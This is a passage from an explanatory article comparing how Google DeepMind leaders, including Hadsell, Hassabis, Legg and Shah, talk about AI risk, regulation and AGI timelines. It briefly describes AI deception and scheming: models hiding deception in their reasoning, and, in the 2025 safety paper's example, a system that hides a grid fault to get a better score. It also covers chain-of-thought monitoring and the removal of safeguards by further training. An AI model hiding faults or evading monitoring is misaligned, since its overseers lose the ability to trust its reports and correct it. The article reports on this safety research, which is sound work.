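She was more specific about uses for generated worlds, and was most excited about education, such as attending a historical event or following a red blood cell around the body. Her joke about keeping out dragons referred to tying the world to a textbook chapter so that the model wouldn't add things that don't belong. This is a kind of safeguard, but it protects the accuracy of a lesson and has little to do with the risks of AGI.

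She also suggested a game in which one player would "adversarially" prompt another player's world, changing it while that player was inside. She was talking about entertainment, though in AI safety adversarial prompting usually means trying to make a model misbehave, often to find its weaknesses. The feature could also let a player frighten or harass somebody, but this risk appears in neither summary of the talk.

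The team has also begun building Genie worlds from Google Street View. In one example, a user can walk across the Golden Gate Bridge, then dive into the water below. In 2021, Hadsell criticised researchers for neglecting privacy and consent, and worlds based on photographs of real streets could raise both issues. Air Street Press' summary includes nothing about either issue in this context.

### Language models and DiffusionGemma

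Hadsell ended her June talk by criticising how much of the field's attention goes to language. Air Street Press reports that she called this a waste, and that she expects the next decade's progress to have little to do with making chatbots bigger. Her complaint was about missed opportunities, not the dangers of large language models. She wanted researchers to apply the same methods to weather, biology, robots and the diversity of life on Earth, which would mean more capabilities research in more fields.

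Hadsell may have said more about large models in her September session at an MIT Technology Review event, but there is no known report of what she said. According to the programme, the session was about what happens when intelligence "starts becoming infrastructure", and would cover reasoning, agents and "real-world execution". Safety could have come up, since AI's failures will matter more if societies come to depend on it as they do on electricity.

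In June she also presented DiffusionGemma, an experimental language model with 26 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had released less than 48 hours earlier. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of noise and cleans it up in several steps, as image generators do, so it can revise any part of the block. In Hadsell's demonstration, its answer was wrong after the first step and right by the third. Easy questions need fewer steps than hard ones, which saves computing time.

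Google DeepMind released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and included code for further training. Open release is risky because the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded, and further training can remove a model's safeguards. But it also lets independent researchers examine the model and find faults the company missed. How much risk a release adds depends largely on whether the model can do anything dangerous that other freely available models can't.

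Air Street Press' account of DiffusionGemma is about speed, self-correction and the trade-offs of the method. The "experimental" label means that the model doesn't replace the standard Gemma 4 models, not that the company considered it dangerous. Hadsell's presentation of the model suggests that she was comfortable with this release, but it doesn't show whether she would support releasing a much more powerful model in the same way.

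## How do her views compare with those of other Google DeepMind leaders?

Other leaders of Google DeepMind have said far more than Hadsell about AGI and catastrophic risk. Demis Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown, Shane Legg is open to slower releases, and Rohin Shah studies how to catch AI systems that deceive people. Hadsell's known concerns have mainly been bias, privacy and inequality. There is no record of her answering most of the questions her colleagues address, so she differs from them largely in the subjects she discusses and only possibly in her opinions.

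### Who leads what since August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described this as formalising his shift from day-to-day management towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the division as a senior vice president, without the CEO title, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he oversees the Gemini models and app, the teams that work with developers, and frontier AI research. That presumably includes Hadsell's unit.

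Hassabis remains the company's best-known voice on AI policy, but Kavukcuoglu now manages its research from day to day and has said much less about risk.

### Hassabis on racing and regulation

Three weeks before the change, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a personal essay on how to govern the most advanced models. He wrote that the field is "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He thinks people can solve the technical problems, but only if they give themselves enough time, and that they are not doing so now. He named the dangers of cyberattacks, then biological and nuclear threats, and later the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves.

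He proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class". Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release, and testers would check them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

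The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months, and eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why Hassabis wants coordination. A weakness of the plan is that the industry would provide most of the money and help design the early tests, although Hassabis told Axios that he envisaged a board with an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

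At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called for some kind of international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, according to ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he described the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots" and thought bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. He also wanted a balance between regulation and opportunity, as The Irish Times reported in *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

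A week later, Hassabis sounded more wary of regulation. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes a Wall Street Journal profile in which he says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin. The two positions are compatible if he wants flexible technical tests and fears detailed laws written too early. They are still in tension over timing, because in July he wanted the new body within months.

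In the same profile, he says he now expects AGI in two to three years, compared with three to five earlier in 2026. This moves the late end of his range from about 2031 to 2029. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. To test for it, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

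### Legg on slower releases and preparing for AGI

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times in September that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the measures that keep it safe, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested slowing the release of frontier models without halting research. Legg thought this was worth considering but said people still needed to discuss how to do it.

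Slower releases would give testers more time and delay misuse by the public. They would do less to reduce the dangers a model poses before release, when employees may already be using it and thieves might steal it.

Legg also kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. He rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Although his forecast looks similar to Hassabis's, Hassabis appears more confident, because Legg uses a less demanding definition of AGI and gives it only even odds.

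Legg now does much of his preparation for AGI through the DeepMind Institute, which he directs with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its subjects range from safety to how everyone could have a stake in growth driven by AI. One of its first essays evaluates 11 policies for managing economic disruption. Legg, who is also the editor-in-chief, argues for the institute on the grounds that the public has begun to take powerful general AI seriously and needs a wider discussion of it.

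### Shah on misalignment

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both work on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote another of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, *The case for reasoning transparency*. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the institute's summary, people can watch these steps for "scheming and deception". They could lose that ability if new designs let models do more of their reasoning internally.

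Shah and Dragan argue that this is not inevitable. Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, describes two remedies they propose. One is for developers or regulators to limit "opaque serial depth", the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence without leaving a readable trace. The alternative is to require developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. According to 凤凰网, the two researchers saw a worrying decline in transparency in GPT-6 Astra and thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to reverse it. They believe companies can keep building more capable models if they protect transparency at the design stage.

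Shah takes misalignment seriously but has not treated catastrophe as the default outcome. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), while still a doctoral student, he put the chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention at about 90%. The remaining 10% would still be an enormous risk if the result were a global catastrophe, so the estimate is consistent with his career in AI safety. The estimate is seven years old, and he may have changed it.

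### Kavukcuoglu and Ibrahim on safety inside the company

Kavukcuoglu has compared AI to aircraft and bridges, arguing that its builders should design safety in from the start. The comparison works well for choices developers make early, such as whether a model's reasoning will be readable. It works less well for a model's abilities, because developers often discover these only by training and testing the model, whereas engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear before building it. Hassabis similarly writes that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology".

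Koray Kavukcuoglu's recent public appearances have been more about strategy. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* is billed as a conversation about how Google is carrying out its AI plans and when autonomous systems will arrive.

Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, has emphasised internal review. In 2022 she, Kavukcuoglu and three colleagues wrote *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, which describes a committee of people from different disciplines that examines projects, papers and collaborations. The company also consulted more than 30 outside experts, in fields including biosecurity and ethics, before it released AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes.

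This resembles the ethics review Hadsell helped introduce at NeurIPS, but a company can review a project long before anyone submits a paper, and can stop it. The disadvantage is that the reviewers work for the organisation whose projects they judge. Outsiders see little of what the committee rejects, so it's hard to know how often it turns down a commercially important project.

### The 2025 paper on AGI safety

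The company's fullest technical account of these dangers is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah, Legg, Dragan and 27 colleagues published in April 2025. It is about harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and it divides them into four kinds. Suppose AI agents help to run a country's power grid:

- **Misuse:** An attacker instructs an AI system to shut down the grid.
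- **Misalignment:** The system knowingly hides a fault to get a better performance score.
- **Mistakes:** The system overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** Many people, companies and AI systems interact in a way that causes harm, though none of them is individually at fault. For example, competing operators might each cut their safety margins until the whole grid is fragile.

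The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, will probably deal with most of the severe mistakes. Structural risks depend heavily on institutions, incentives and norms, which a developer can't fix by changing a model.

To prevent misuse, the paper proposes testing models for dangerous abilities, then restricting access to those abilities and protecting the models from theft. To address misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well, using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. It also proposes monitoring the model and limiting its access to other systems in case the training fails. The paper describes it as plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030.

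Most of the risks Hadsell named in 2021 fall outside the paper's two main subjects. Deepfakes are a form of misuse, but a hiring model that repeats past bias without anyone intending it is closer to a mistake, and widening inequality is largely structural. The paper also excludes harms as small in scale as one company's unfair hiring, however serious they are for the applicants.

Hadsell is not an author of the paper. This may reflect only the division of work, since its authors included many of the company's safety specialists and it is about AI that excels at non-physical tasks. Most of the company's researchers are not authors either, which does not mean that they disagreed with it.

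### Where they agree and differ

| Person | Risks named | Who is responsible | What should be done | When AGI is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadsell (2021) | Bias, loss of privacy, inequality, deepfakes | Everyone, especially researchers | Discuss harms in papers and review their ethics | No statement found |
| Hassabis (2026) | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control | Leading AI companies, overseen by a standards body | Test models before release and slow down together if necessary | Two to three years from October 2026 |
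| Legg (2026) | Capabilities outpacing safety | The industry, with wider public discussion | Consider slower releases | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 |
| Kavukcuoglu (2022 and undated) | Biosecurity, in a joint article | Developers, by implication | Design safety in from the start | No statement found |
| Ibrahim (2022) | Biosecurity, in the same article | The company, with outside advice | Review projects internally | No statement found |
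| Shah (2025 and 2026) | Misuse and misalignment, including deception | Developers and regulators | Keep reasoning readable and monitor models | Powerful AI plausible by 2030, in a joint paper |

The lists of risks overlap more than the table shows. Hassabis wants companies to watermark AI-generated images, which would help with the deepfakes Hadsell mentioned. But his essay does not discuss bias or privacy, and the report of her 2021 talk does not discuss biological weapons or loss of control.

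Hadsell and Hassabis both want help from outside the field in developing AI responsibly. Hassabis writes that questions about values and the economy after AGI "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But Hadsell placed the first duty to act on the individual author of a paper, while Hassabis places it on the company that releases a model. His approach seems better suited to the largest models, because a company can release one without submitting a paper to any conference.

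Both proposals put a check between finished research and the public. A conference reviewer reads an author's description of a method, whereas the standards body would test the model itself. But Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and a specialised weather model from Hadsell's own unit might also be exempt. Authors' discussions of harm could still be useful for such work.

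Hadsell's views on when AGI will arrive are unknown. She reportedly has doubts about bigger chatbots, but these are about which research will matter. They are compatible with Hassabis's forecast if other methods, such as world models, contribute to AGI.

### Why the statements differ

Timing partly explains the difference. Hadsell made her main statement on risk in a 2021 talk, five years before Hassabis and Legg made theirs, when AI agents that could break into computer networks were not yet a practical problem. But concern about catastrophe already existed at DeepMind. In LessWrong's *Q&A with Shane Legg on risks from AI* (2011), Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.

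Their jobs probably matter more. Legg and Shah work on AGI and its safety, and Hassabis has spent months discussing rules with governments, while Hadsell manages research on subjects such as weather and robots. The company also divides responsibility for risk. When it announced the 2025 paper, it said Legg led a council on AGI safety and Ibrahim co-chaired another that reviewed the company's work more generally. Kavukcuoglu, whose career in research management is the closest to Hadsell's, has also said little publicly about catastrophic risk, though one example is weak evidence of a pattern.

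The effects of audience and job on what a speaker emphasizes are hard to separate, because organizers usually invite people to speak about their work. Hadsell discussed bias and inequality at an event for LGBTQ people in technology, and embeddings at a conference for engineers. Hassabis's October remarks show that one person's emphasis can vary between a summit and a magazine profile. One would need to hear Hadsell speak about AGI to an audience interested in policy to tell the two explanations apart.

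Company messaging may explain some of the leaders' shared language about building AI responsibly for everyone's benefit, but it can't easily explain their differences. Manyika has said that the only AI race Google wants to be in is the race to get the technology right, while Hassabis says the whole field is in a commercial and geopolitical race. The institute also said in its launch announcement that its contributors would not always agree. Still, some of the leaders' bluntest recent criticism was of a competitor's product, GPT-6 Astra. That criticism may be correct, but it shows less independence than criticism of Gemini would.

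Hadsell may think that her colleagues exaggerate catastrophic risk, or she may share their fears and leave the subject to them. Her known statements are consistent with either possibility. Hassabis and Legg have said publicly whether they think the leading companies should be prepared to slow down. Hadsell has not, and her answer would be the clearest sign of whether she disagrees with them.
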